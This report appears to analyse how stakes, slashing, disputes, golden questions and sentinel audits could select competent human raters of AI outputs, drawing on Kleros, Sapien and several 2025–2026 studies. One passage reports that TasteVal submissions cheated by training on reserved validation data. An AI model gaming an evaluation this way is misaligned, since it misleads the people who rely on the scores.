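# Using stakes, random assignment and disputes to select competent human raters of AI outputs

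## What the mechanism consists of and what it is asked to do

Companies that develop AI pay people, called raters, to judge what their systems produce. A rater may choose the better of two answers to the same question, score a single answer, or check whether a model has broken a rule. Developers use the ratings to train, test and supervise models.

One proposal for getting better ratings comes from online courts that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. Each rater deposits money or tokens, called the stake, and software assigns the work at random. Each rating is then judged right or wrong, a step called settlement. A rater whose rating is upheld gets the stake back along with a fee. Otherwise the rater loses some or all of the stake, a penalty that practitioners call slashing. Anyone who thinks a rating is wrong can dispute it by depositing a bond, and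 collects a reward if the dispute succeeds. These terms are meant to attract people who know the subject and deter those who don't.

### A buyer who cannot check the work

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two answers to a hard organic chemistry question is better. It hires raters because nobody on its staff can judge the answers, which also means that nobody there can tell from a rater's verdict whether the rater knows the chemistry. A bluffer, meaning a rater who takes a task without the skill it needs, can write a justification that looks as good to the laboratory as an expert's.

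Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. They pointed out that how far to trust a judgement depends on who gave it and how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task, so the same rater can be an expert on one half of a question and bluff on the other. But the leading algorithms of the time treated all evaluations as if they came from a single source of uniform quality.

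*Proof of Quality* (Stone, 2026) describes two older remedies available to buyers that failed at Sapien, a data-labelling company where Stone is chief executive. Reputation scores were easy to build, so a bad actor could earn a high score over some weeks and then exploit it on one valuable task. Internal review meant adding reviewers to check other reviewers, which left the company with agreement among its own people but no proof that any of them was right. Stone is selling the alternative, but the complaint about internal review holds regardless, because a reviewer who lacks the skill to check the work only adds another opinion.

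### Honesty, effort and competence

A rater is honest if she reports what she believes. She makes an effort if she does the work before forming that belief. She is competent if the belief she ends up with is likely to be true. Honesty and effort are choices, so changing a rater's pay can change them, but higher pay can't make her competent in the time it takes to rate an answer. For example, a rater who doesn't know Korean can't learn it in time to judge an answer written in Korean.

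A scheme can succeed completely at securing honesty and effort and still do nothing for competence. Suppose a conscientious rater who knows no chemistry compares two answers to a chemistry question. She reads both twice, looks up the terms and reports exactly what she thinks. Paying her more for care will make her more careful, but her verdict may still be little better than a coin toss. Money can improve competence only by changing who takes the job. This report counts her as a bluffer, though she means no harm, and a buyer who screens out only liars and random clickers will let her through.

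Some numbers show how a stake might do that. Raters compare pairs of technical answers. An expert picks the better answer 85% of the time and a bluffer 55%. A rating that settlement upholds earns $10; one that it overturns earns nothing and costs the rater a $20 stake. Careful work costs the expert $3 worth of effort, while bluffing costs nothing. If settlement always finds the right answer, the average result per rating is:

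- expert: 0.85 × $10 − 0.15 × $20 − $3 = $2.50
- bluffer: 0.55 × $10 − 0.45 × $20 = −$3.50

The conscientious non-chemist does worst. If she is also right 55% of the time and puts $3 worth of effort into each rating, she loses $6.50. These terms give experts a reason to stay and everyone else a reason to leave, whatever their motives. But the calculations assume that ratings are always settled correctly, and a laboratory that could do that would not need the raters.

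### One case in the Kleros court

The best-documented working version of the mechanism is Kleros, a court for online disputes that has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018. Its jurors correspond to raters because they are strangers who judge somebody's work for a fee. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) explains the procedure with an invented case. Alice, an entrepreneur in France, hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website. She thinks the result is poor, he replies that he did what they agreed, and the couple of hundred dollars in dispute would not pay for a lawyer. Their agreement is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money and releases it on set conditions. The contract names Kleros as arbitrator and lists the possible rulings: reimburse Alice, give Bob another week, or pay Bob. Jurors can also refuse to arbitrate.

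Jurors deposit a stake before any dispute arises. Chief, a software developer in Nairobi, has deposited 2,000 PNK, Kleros's own token, in the Website Quality court, which calls for HTML, JavaScript and web design. Courts form a tree with a General Court at the root, and a juror who stakes in a specialised court also stakes in every court above it. Where the tree branches, a juror can commit a given token to only one branch. Lesaege and colleagues argue that if jurors could sit everywhere, some would join every court to collect the most fees, whereas having to choose pushes them towards what they know best. Nobody tests Chief's knowledge of JavaScript, and Kleros tells newcomers in its juror tutorial that they "have to vet themselves". The tutorial lists a minimum stake of 1,000 PNK for the beginners' court and 1,600 for the Curation court.

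When Alice sends the case to Kleros, the software randomly picks Chief, Benito (a programmer in Cusco) and Alexandru (in Romania) from almost 3,000 candidates. The draw is stake-weighted, meaning that a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to the number of tokens they have staked. In effect, the software draws tokens and then looks up who owns them, so a large holder can be drawn twice for the same panel and cast two votes. The designers allow this because, with a limit of one vote per account, a rich participant could spread the same tokens over many accounts, or Sybil identities, and gain an advantage over honest jurors.

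The three jurors have three days to read the evidence and vote. In the full procedure, each submits a hash, a digital fingerprint of the vote mixed with a secret random number. Once voting closes, they reveal the vote and the number, and the smart contract checks that the two produce the same fingerprint. Until then, no juror can copy another's vote unless someone leaks it. A juror who never reveals loses at least as much as one who votes the wrong way. In practice, according to Kleros's FAQ, votes are hidden in only three courts: the General Court on the Gnosis blockchain and the Spanish General Courts on Gnosis and Ethereum. Kleros also concedes there that it has no specific way to make sure that jurors reviewed the evidence. Jurors must write a short justification, and the penalty is supposed to give them enough reason to review the evidence.

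Kleros settles a case by counting votes, with no further test of who deserved to win. Suppose two jurors vote to reimburse Alice and the third votes to pay Bob. If the ruling stands, the two votes for Alice are coherent, which in Kleros means that they match the final ruling, and the third is incoherent. The third juror loses a deposit. The court sets the deposit for each vote as a percentage of its minimum stake, so Chief never had his whole 2,000 PNK at risk on one vote. The coherent jurors divide the fees and the lost deposit equally. With the chemistry example's figures of a $10 fee for each juror and a $20 deposit, they split $30 in fees plus the $20 deposit, so each receives $25.

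Bob can appeal. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last plus one, so three jurors become seven, then fifteen, then thirty-one, and the cost of paying them rises at the same rate. Both sides usually have to put up money for the next round. Outsiders may contribute to either side and receive a share of the loser's deposit if they backed the winner, so this money serves as a challenger's bond. The final ruling then determines which jurors were coherent in every earlier round. If Chief alone had sided with Bob and a later panel had agreed with Chief, Chief would have collected all the fees and both lost deposits from the first round, $70 on the figures above. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect, and it gives jurors some reason to vote against a majority they think is wrong.

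In Kleros, once a panel passes a set size, the next appeal moves up the tree of courts to a larger panel of less specialised jurors. The General Court's policy gives the example of a dispute over an English-to-Korean translation that reaches jurors who may know no Korean. Under the policy, jurors who could not be expected to have the necessary skill should vote to uphold the lower ruling if they see no sign of bribery or another attack. The higher panels are meant to make corruption expensive. A wrong ruling that unskilled jurors reached honestly in the specialised court has a fair chance of surviving their review.

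### The claim that the unskilled will leave

Kleros doesn't require jurors to identify themselves or prove they are qualified. It answers the objection that jurors should be vetted by asking "Who vets the vetters?" and arguing that people who choose courts that suit their skills will make money on average, while those who don't will lose money and tend to give up. In *Decentralized justice*, a 2023 review by members and a contractor of the cooperative behind Kleros, Ast, George and colleagues put the premise differently, saying that jurors who consistently vote with the majority gain on average and dissenters lose. The two claims coincide only where the majority is competent.

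The mathematics in the long paper concerns effort. Lesaege and colleagues compare two strategies on a panel of M jurors. An "honest" juror spends effort worth e and finds the winning answer with probability p. A "lazy" one skips the evidence and hits the winning answer with probability t, which is no higher than p, perhaps by always siding with the contractor. With f for the fee per juror and D for the deposit, and with everyone else on the panel honest, careful work pays and laziness loses money when

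(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e > 0 > (t/p)(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D.

The left side is the careful juror's average return, and the right side is the lazy juror's. Some jurors in the model may need less effort than others to reach an honest ruling, but p is the same for everyone who tries. The model therefore omits jurors who work hard but are bad at the job, which is the case a buyer of expert ratings fears most.

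Treating the lazy juror as the bluffer, though, gives a less reassuring result than the earlier calculation. With three jurors, a $10 fee, a $20 deposit, $3 of effort, and accuracies of 85% and 55%, the expert now makes about $6.90 a case. The bluffer loses about 65 cents, compared with $3.50 before. The bluffer loses less because of redistribution, which gives the bluffer a share of an expert's deposit whenever the bluffer happens to be right and the expert is wrong.

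Suppose three bluffers judge a case with two options, and the majority answer stands. If one dissents, that juror loses $20 and the other two split it. The money stays within the panel, so the three keep their $30 in fees and average $10 each per case. Three careful experts would each clear $7 after accounting for their effort. A founder of Kleros described this property early on as an attraction. In *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a discussion Jon opened on an Ethereum research forum, the reply from Kleros was that one juror's loss is another's gain, so jurors as a group come out ahead once fees are added. This also means that unskilled jurors, as a group, lose money only to skilled ones. A court that starts with few experts therefore puts little financial pressure on unskilled jurors to leave, and the founders' claim depends on the pool already being fairly competent.

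In its reply to critics in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, the cooperative has since accepted that some parties may prefer a qualified group of jurors, and said that it was researching ways to provide one. Ast and colleagues sketch a way to do this that would bring back vetting but have jurors do it. People with a certain expertise would apply to join a reserved list, and the court would rule on whether a disputed applicant qualifies.

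### From focal points to labelled data

The idea that voters will converge on the truth goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked where two people should go to meet in New York tomorrow if they cannot communicate. Lesaege and colleagues give the usual answer as noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, while Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, gives Times Square. Either works if both people think of it. An answer that people converge on in this way is called a focal point or Schelling point, and the two versions suggest that it depends on who is guessing.

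*SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) turned the idea into a payment rule. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, wanted to give a blockchain the dollar price of its currency without trusting any one source. He illustrated his approach with two prisoners who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100000, because it looks special and they expect the other prisoner to see that too. In SchellingCoin, users would submit a hash of the price, reveal the price in the next block of transactions, and earn a reward if their figure fell in the middle half of those submitted. Buterin called the truth "arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there", so users would report the true price because they expected others to do the same.

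His examples were the price of ether, the temperature in Berlin and world GDP. Finding such answers takes some effort but no rare skill, so the hard part was getting people to report them honestly. Late in the proposal he extended the mechanism to long computations and named almost every part of the later schemes: one machine does the work, the network rechecks a random 1% of it, a deposit covers bad answers, and anyone who redoes the work and finds a fault can call for a check. Here too, any machine could do the job. Ast and colleagues trace the idea from there through Paul Sztorc's Truthcoin and the prediction market Augur to Kleros, which they credit with first applying it to disputes. Disputes brought in a different kind of question, such as whether a website meets a specification, which many people cannot judge however honest they are.

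Jon, an early critic who worked on these incentives at the Ethereum Foundation, described a juror who can see that most people would favour one side but has an argument that might change their minds. The payments reward that juror for keeping quiet and voting with the majority. The reply was that appeals should solve this, since later jurors can read the earlier justifications. Hochgürtel doubts that there is usually a focal point to find, because parties to an obvious case would have settled, and says that any focal point that does exist may be a shared prejudice or misconception. In AI rating, a preference for length could be one. Stone reports that labellers consistently prefer wordy answers even when shorter ones are more accurate. If raters know this about each other, the longer answer is the safe vote, and an expert who sees that the short one is correct has to risk their stake by voting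 against the expected majority.

Stone's company, Sapien, nonetheless built the same mechanism for AI data. In its *Proof of Quality*, contributors stake tokens before taking complex tasks and can lose them if peers with higher reputation scores fail their work. Stone promises a "natural sorting mechanism" in which good evaluators stake more and earn more while guessers drop out, much as the Kleros founders had promised for jurors. In the first live workflow, in March 2026, validators judged whether the existing label on an image should stand, and Sapien held their stakes until they reached a consensus. Settlement again depends on agreement, since Sapien says that validators who align with the others earn rewards and the rest face slashing.

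Sapien planned to use track records as well as stakes, restricting specialised tasks to validators whose earlier work in the field had passed review. In May 2026 it told its token holders that it would no longer require collateral on every project and that the thesis of "stake to validate on everything" had to evolve. It now aims at fields such as security, robotics and medical imaging, where customers can bring their own pools of credentialed reviewers. Selecting reviewers by their credentials deals with much of the competence problem before anyone deposits a token.

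## Choosing what a rating is checked against

A stake attracts people whose ratings match the settlement rule, and they may not be the people who judge answers well. Suppose a buyer settles ratings by always favouring the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is better 70% of the time. A bluffer who always picks the longer answer never loses a stake. An expert who finds the better answer 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to length, loses more than a third of her stakes. Over time the scheme would fill up with raters who pick the longer answer.

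Hiring qualified raters doesn't help if their stakes are settled against the wrong measure. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 26,804 comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians chose between outputs from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored outputs from −2 to +2, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content. The study concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. A laboratory that settled stakes by what other clinicians preferred would be paying doctors to predict one another's preferences rather than to judge safety.

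### How an unreliable check shrinks the gap

Even a check that measures the right thing makes mistakes. Take the expert and the bluffer from the chemistry example, who are right 85% and 55% of the time, and a check that is right 70% of the time whatever the rater says. With two options to choose from, the check upholds a rating when both are right or both are wrong:

- expert: 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64%
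- bluffer: 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 52%

A gap of 30 points has shrunk to 12, and on the terms in that example the expert would now lose money too. In general, if a rater's accuracy is a and the check's accuracy is c, the check upholds a share ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) of the rater's work. Subtracting the bluffer's share from the expert's gives

gap after the check = (2c − 1) × (expert's accuracy − bluffer's accuracy).

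A check that is right 90% of the time keeps four-fifths of the gap, and one that tosses a coin leaves nothing.

The buyer also needs many more ratings to tell the two people apart. Suppose the buyer accepts about a 5% chance of mistaking an expert for a bluffer, and the same chance of the reverse. The buyer then needs about 22 settled ratings per rater with a perfect check, and about 180 with the 70% check.

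The formula assumes that the check errs equally often on right and wrong ratings. If it doesn't, (2c − 1) becomes the chance that the check upholds a right rating minus the chance that it upholds a wrong one. That difference can be negative on some kinds of item even when overall accuracy is fairly high. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge matched the author's labels for safety risk 72.2% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The AI judge matched none of the 11 labels in cases the author had labelled risky. If it had been the check, a rater who agreed with the author on those cases would have lost the stake every time. One person wrote both the test items and the labels, so the pilot can't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason to test a check separately on rare, dangerous cases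 before using it to settle stakes.

### Five ways to settle a rating

A buyer has five main options. Known-answer questions are tasks whose correct answer the buyer already holds, mixed in with ordinary work.

| Reference | Main cost | Main source of error | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | Establishing the answers, and paying for ratings that tell the buyer nothing new | Questions easier than the real work, or recognisable | Large volumes of similar tasks with clear answers |
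| Outcomes that arrive later | Delay, and sometimes an experiment | Luck, or a measure that people can game | Forecasts, code, experimental plans |
| Expert audit of a random sample | Expert time for every item in the sample | Disagreement among experts | Specialist work with explicit criteria |
| Majority of other raters | Several ratings of each item | Mistakes that most of the pool shares | Tasks that most of the pool can do |
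| Judge who hears a dispute | A careful hearing for each contested rating | Wrong ratings that nobody contests | Work whose faults are easy to demonstrate once found |

Checking ratings against later outcomes is attractive because the buyer doesn't have to trust anyone's opinion of the right answer. Outcomes can also settle questions on which opinion is useless. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in long tasks, includes a set of engineering questions on which judges saw only the two candidates. Pairs of judges picked the same candidate 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Human reviewers who had learned the outcomes expressed a clear preference in 172 judgements, and 170 of those agreed with the benchmark's label. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of using outcomes, because trivial questions had already been filtered out, which would lower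 agreement between the judges, and hindsight makes agreement easy.

Producing an outcome can take far more work than producing a rating. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement by having a person or a model design machine-learning experiments, which a separate coding agent then ran. Each of the eight tasks took about 30 hours to build. A single attempt could use 40 hours on a high-end processor and take five days, and the human baseline required 24 experts, even though Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback. They also had to search the results for cheating, and found that a third of the invalid submissions involved training on data that the rules reserved for validation. If a rater judges whether a safety plan would work against a much more capable model, the outcome won't be known within the time that the buyer can reasonably hold the rater's stake.

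An expert audit is quicker. If an audit costs $60 and the buyer audits one rating in twenty, the audits add $3 to the cost of each rating. Because the buyer draws the sample after the work is finished, raters cannot save their effort for the ratings that will be audited. The reliability of an audit depends heavily on how much the criteria leave to judgement. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in physical settings respond to risk, two experts independently scored 400 responses on specific fields, such as the source of the risk and the proposed next action. Their agreement on each field was between 0.97 and 1, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An audit with a checklist that explicit is almost as dependable as a known answer.

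A majority vote needs no expert but, as in Kleros, it depends on a pool of raters who are already fairly competent. If three other raters make their mistakes independently and each is right 85% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 57% of the time. By the formula, checking against the more skilled majority preserves 26 of the 30 points between expert and bluffer, while checking against the less skilled one preserves between four and five.

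A dispute system concentrates spending on contested ratings, so the buyer can afford a better judge for each. However, a wrong rating that nobody contests is treated as correct. Suppose the judge is always right, and challengers contest only 40% of wrong ratings and no correct ones. The expert then keeps the stake 94% of the time and the bluffer 82%, the same 12-point gap as with a check that is right 70% of the time.

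### What makes a good known-answer question

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a principal-agent model to study known-answer questions, which they call golden questions. Economists commonly use such models when one party pays another whose effort it can't observe. The rater's commitment is a number between 0 and 1. In one version, a rater with commitment 0.8 judges carefully 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. The company first announces a base payment, plus a bonus if its estimate of the rater's commitment, calculated from n golden questions, clears a threshold. The rater then picks the commitment that best balances pay and effort.

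Adding golden questions helps less in this model than ordinary statistics would suggest. If raters' effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging a good rater would fall exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. But as the test becomes more precise, raters can safely relax until they are only just above the threshold, where luck still affects whether they pass. Liu and colleagues proved that if the company wants to hold effort at its ideal level, the variance of the test result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half. Raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the remaining luck. Paying in proportion to the average score reduces the company's loss faster, at a rate of 1/n, but gives it less control over how hard raters work.

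The model implies that a golden question must have an answer that is certain, because otherwise a wrong response may only reflect a different opinion. This rules out much of what AI companies ask raters to judge. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, used features of the conversation such as length, structure and flattery to predict which of two AI responses a person would choose. Its accuracy levelled off at about 66%. The model also implies that golden questions must look like the rest of the work, or raters will recognise them and take care only on those questions.

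To find suitable questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues scored the pairs awaiting annotation with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer, and kept the pairs on which it was most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred such questions, since raters can more easily exploit a small set, and having human experts filter the final set.

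They then recruited 90 people through Prolific to choose the safer of two responses. Each person answered nine questions, two of them golden, and earned £1, plus a £0.50 bonus for getting both golden questions right. Half saw golden questions that the reward model had picked. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, as in survey attention checks. The table gives average accuracy on the seven ordinary questions.

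| Type of golden question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated people better, as the theory predicts. But with only seven ordinary questions each, 11 points is less than one extra correct answer per person. More important for a buyer of expertise, even the people who failed were right four times in five, on tasks that had fairly clear answers and called for attention more than knowledge. Choosing questions by certainty also tends to select tasks like these, because the pairs that a reward model ranks with high certainty are often obvious to a bluffer too. To expose bluffers, the buyer needs questions that specialists answer with confidence and others get wrong. Specialists usually have to write these questions,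 and the buyer has to replace them once raters start sharing the answers.

### When an AI assistant does most of the work

Many raters now start from an AI model's suggested answer and correct it where necessary. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) showed why paying these raters for accuracy works badly. If the model is wrong with probability p, a rater who accepts every suggestion unread is still right with probability 1 − p. Careful checking improves the result only on the few tasks where the model is wrong.

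Suppose checking costs the rater $3 worth of effort and catches every error, and the buyer pays only for correct answers. Checking raises the chance of payment by the assistant's error rate, so it is worthwhile only if that rate times the payment is at least $3. The buyer therefore has to pay at least $15 per correct answer if the assistant errs on one task in five, and at least $300 if it errs on one in a hundred. Yin and colleagues credit Bastani and Cachon with identifying this problem in 2025, and call it incentive collapse.

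The paper extends the earlier result to any payment that depends only on whether answers are correct, including bonuses for a high overall score and payments based on known-answer questions. In the proof, a little more effort raises accuracy by an amount proportional to p, so to make that effort worthwhile, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by p. If pay rises linearly and can't be negative, the expected payment must grow like 1/p. A curved schedule can do better by staying flat at low accuracy and rising steeply near perfect accuracy. But if one schedule has to sustain effort however good the assistant becomes, its slope at accuracy x must be at least a constant over 1 − x. Adding up those slopes gives a payment that, for a risk-neutral rater, grows like log(1/p), which is much slower than 1/p but still unbounded.

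The proof does not cover a buyer who changes the payment schedule as the assistant improves, for instance by paying one bonus for a run of flawless ratings and making the required run longer over time. Someone would then have to check every rating in the run.

Yin and colleagues also assume that payments are never negative, but with a stake the rater can lose money. In the example with one error in a hundred, the buyer could pay a $10 fee and require a $290 stake, and it would be worthwhile for the rater to check the output. A stake can therefore keep fees low, but the amount at risk grows as the assistant improves. If the test of the rating is right only 70% of the time, the fee and stake together have to reach $750, and a rater who never makes a mistake would still lose the stake on 30% of ratings.

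Their remedy is the sentinel audit. On a small random share of tasks, the buyer deliberately shows the rater a suggestion known to be wrong and pays a bonus if the rater supplies the right answer, which the buyer already knows. Ordinary known-answer questions don't test this, because the assistant usually gets them right and a rater who accepts everything passes. With sentinels, the return on effort depends on how often the buyer plants errors, not on how often the assistant errs. In the simplest version of the model, the rater's effort equals the share of sentinels times the bonus. In the dollar example, planting an error in one task in ten and paying $30 for catching it gives an expected bonus of $3 per task, which just covers the $3 cost of effort, whether the assistant errs on one ordinary task in five or one in a thousand.

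Sentinels work only if raters can't spot them without doing the task. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the assistant's suggestions in plausible ways, or reusing real mistakes that earlier raters corrected, since these look natural. Raters can know something about which tasks are sentinels. The incentive depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking task is a sentinel, and it disappears only if they think there is no chance.

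The experiments used real datasets but simulated raters. In one, the buyer wanted to estimate approval of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 US election, and the sentinel scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision. In another, on protein properties, it cost about 70% less. Large savings were to be expected, because the other methods had to keep effort high by paying for accuracy alone, which the theory had already shown to be expensive. The scheme still outperformed the alternatives when the simulated raters responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the buyer had assumed.

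The model assumes that raters know how often the assistant errs, but real raters can be wrong about this. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability change their effort. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so even motivated raters may miss a larger share of errors as the assistant improves. Planted errors might help by making errors less rare.

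Like the Kleros model, this one leaves out raters who work hard but lack skill, because in this model anyone who makes a full effort catches every error. In practice, sentinels could expose such raters if the planted errors were as subtle as the assistant's own, but the buyer would again need someone who knows the subject well enough to plant them.

### When the experts disagree

In the cases so far, the buyer could pay someone for the right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied work where that is doubtful. They wanted to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a skill that matters if models are to take over some of that research under human supervision. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored the three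 proposals for each question from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. It rose only among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68% across 65 comparisons. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs with strong confidence and scores at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that experienced researchers would match the labels 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs, though this estimate often combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

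These figures show how often an expert would keep a stake that depended on another expert's opinion. On the 92 selected pairs, a researcher as good as those in the study would keep it about 77% of the time, against 50% for someone tossing a coin. The buyer would need around 30 settled ratings to tell the two apart, by the same 5% standard as before. On the full range of proposals, the researcher would keep the stake 53% of the time, and the buyer would need about 3,000 ratings. The filter makes the reference usable by discarding most of the work. Only 18 of the 135 possible pairs of proposals written for the same question reached the benchmark.

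Experts can be right more or less often than they agree. If two experts make independent mistakes in choosing between two options, 77% agreement would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share a fashionable but mistaken view about which methods work, they could agree just as often and be right much less often. The discussions revealed real disputes about techniques as well as simple misreadings, and more time might have prevented some of the misreadings. The schedule allowed 90 minutes for the first scoring of 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. But with an hour of discussion for each group of five questions, the scoring already took about 90 hours of researchers' time, roughly an hour for every pair in the final benchmark.

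Expert labels also penalise raters for being right where the experts are wrong, because those raters lose their stake. The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored research judgement by the results of experiments, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline and needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The two studies tested different skills and different models, so the difference in results may have little to do with what the answers were checked against. But a test scored against expert opinion could not have shown that a model had better judgement than the experts.

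## Setting the fee and the stake

The buyer chooses the fee and the stake, and together they fix how often a rater has to be right to avoid losing money. If settlement upholds a share a of her ratings, her average return before effort is a × fee − (1 − a) × stake. Setting that to zero gives

break-even accuracy = stake ÷ (stake + fee).

In the chemistry example, the fee is $10 and the stake is $20, so the break-even accuracy is two-thirds. Before accounting for effort, the expert, who is right 85% of the time, gains $5.50 per rating on average, and the bluffer, who is right 55% of the time, loses $3.50. If careful work takes $3 of effort per rating, it raises the expert's break-even accuracy to about 77%.

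Doubling both the fee and the stake doesn't change the break-even accuracy, but it makes care more valuable. Suppose the expert could save her $3 of effort by skimming, but would then be no more accurate than the bluffer. Being careful turns 30% of her ratings from wrong to right, and each of those is worth the fee plus the stake, or $30, so she gains an average of $9 per rating for $3 of effort. The ratio of stake to fee therefore roughly determines who takes the job, while their sum determines whether those people do it properly.

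Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan address the second problem in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025). In their model, annotators compare pairs of AI answers and choose how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They want a payment rule that makes truthful reporting a rater's best choice when the others are truthful, and that prevents an "uninformed equilibrium", in which raters settle into answering without looking at the task. They also want the rule to have a property they call effort competitiveness. They propose a family of rules, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can meet all three requirements. Even such a rule would not help with the conscientious non-chemist.

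### Why the stake has a ceiling

A higher stake raises the break-even accuracy, but too high a stake drives out experts, because they make mistakes too. The expert's fees average $8.50 a rating, which leaves $5.50 after the cost of her effort to cover lost stakes. She loses the stake on 15% of her ratings, so she leaves if it exceeds about $36.70. The bluffer loses money at any stake above $12.22, and about $11 a rating at $36.70, so the useful range is from $12.22 to about $36.70.

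The maximum stake drops quickly as the work gets harder. A specialist who is right 75% of the time, perhaps because the questions are at the limit of current knowledge, leaves once the stake passes $18, so the $20 stake in the example would drive her out even if she were the best rater available.

An unreliable check lowers the ceiling further, because it takes stakes from people who were right. With the check that is right 70% of the time, settlement upholds 64% of the expert's ratings and 52% of the bluffer's. At a $10 fee the bluffer stays until the stake passes $10.83, but the expert has already left at $9.44. No stake keeps her and repels him. The buyer has to raise the fee first, and the fee at which a workable stake appears is

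lowest workable fee = effort × (1 − bluffer's upheld share) ÷ (expert's upheld share − bluffer's upheld share).

For the 70% check that is $3 × 0.48 ÷ 0.12, or $12.

| How often the check is right | Fee must exceed | Stakes that work at a $10 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.50 | $12.22 to $36.67 |
| 90% | $5.75 | $11.74 to $21.82 |
| 80% | $7.83 | $11.28 to $14.14 |
| 70% | $12.00 | none |
| 60% | $24.50 | none |

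Just above the minimum, the scheme works only on average and very slowly. With the 70% check, a $15 fee and a $17 stake, the expert nets an average of 48 cents per rating and the bluffer loses an average of 36 cents. After 100 ratings, nearly two in five experts would still be behind, and nearly two in five bluffers would be ahead.

The $3 also has to include what the expert could have earned elsewhere in that time. If those earnings add $5, the fee under the 70% check has to exceed $32. Experts can usually earn more elsewhere than bluffers can, so this cost falls mostly on the experts the buyer wants to hire.

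The break-even formula also gives a quick check on other schemes. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people, AI models and ordinary programs audit the steps of an AI system's reasoning. In its worked example, a human auditor earns 6 for a correct vote and faces a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, but the system imposes the penalty at most half the time. An honest auditor who errs on 30% of votes gains 3.0 per vote, and one who always votes wrongly loses 4.0. Huang and colleagues conclude that honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose. However, the average penalty for a wrong vote is only 4, so the break-even accuracy is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%, and an auditor who guesses by tossing a coin still gains 1.0 per vote.

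### Raters who misjudge themselves, fear losses or lack money

All these calculations assume that raters know how accurate they are, care only about their average return and have the money to deposit. The next table drops these assumptions one at a time, using the $10 fee, the $20 stake and a perfect check.

| Rater | Actual accuracy | What she expects per rating | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
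| Expert who knows her accuracy | 85% | gain of $2.50 | stays |
| Bluffer who knows her accuracy | 55% | loss of $3.50 | leaves |
| Bluffer who believes she is right 80% of the time | 55% | gain of $4.00 | stays, and loses $3.50 |
| Expert who believes she is right 75% of the time | 85% | loss of $0.50 | leaves |
| Expert who strongly dislikes losses | 85% | gain of $2.50 | probably leaves |
| Expert without $20 | 85% | gain of $2.50 | cannot enter |

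The stake sorts people by how accurate they believe they are. Overconfident bluffers should eventually learn from experience, but after ten ratings 27% of bluffers would have made money, and 18% of experts would have been better off not taking part, once their effort is counted.

Testing oneself beforehand isn't always reliable either. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026), AI agents built models to predict market returns and reported how accurate they expected the models to be. Accuracy was measured as a correlation, and actual scores were mostly around 0.1. Of 162 runs that reported an estimate, 39 overstated their score by more than 0.2, mainly because some agents tested their models on randomly chosen days, whose data were nearly identical to those of neighbouring days in the training set. An agent that staked on such an estimate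 would be the overconfident bluffer in the table. An agent could just as easily have underestimated its model, since 96% of the valid runs scored below zero on an official practice period, yet 98% went on to score above zero in all four of the later test periods.

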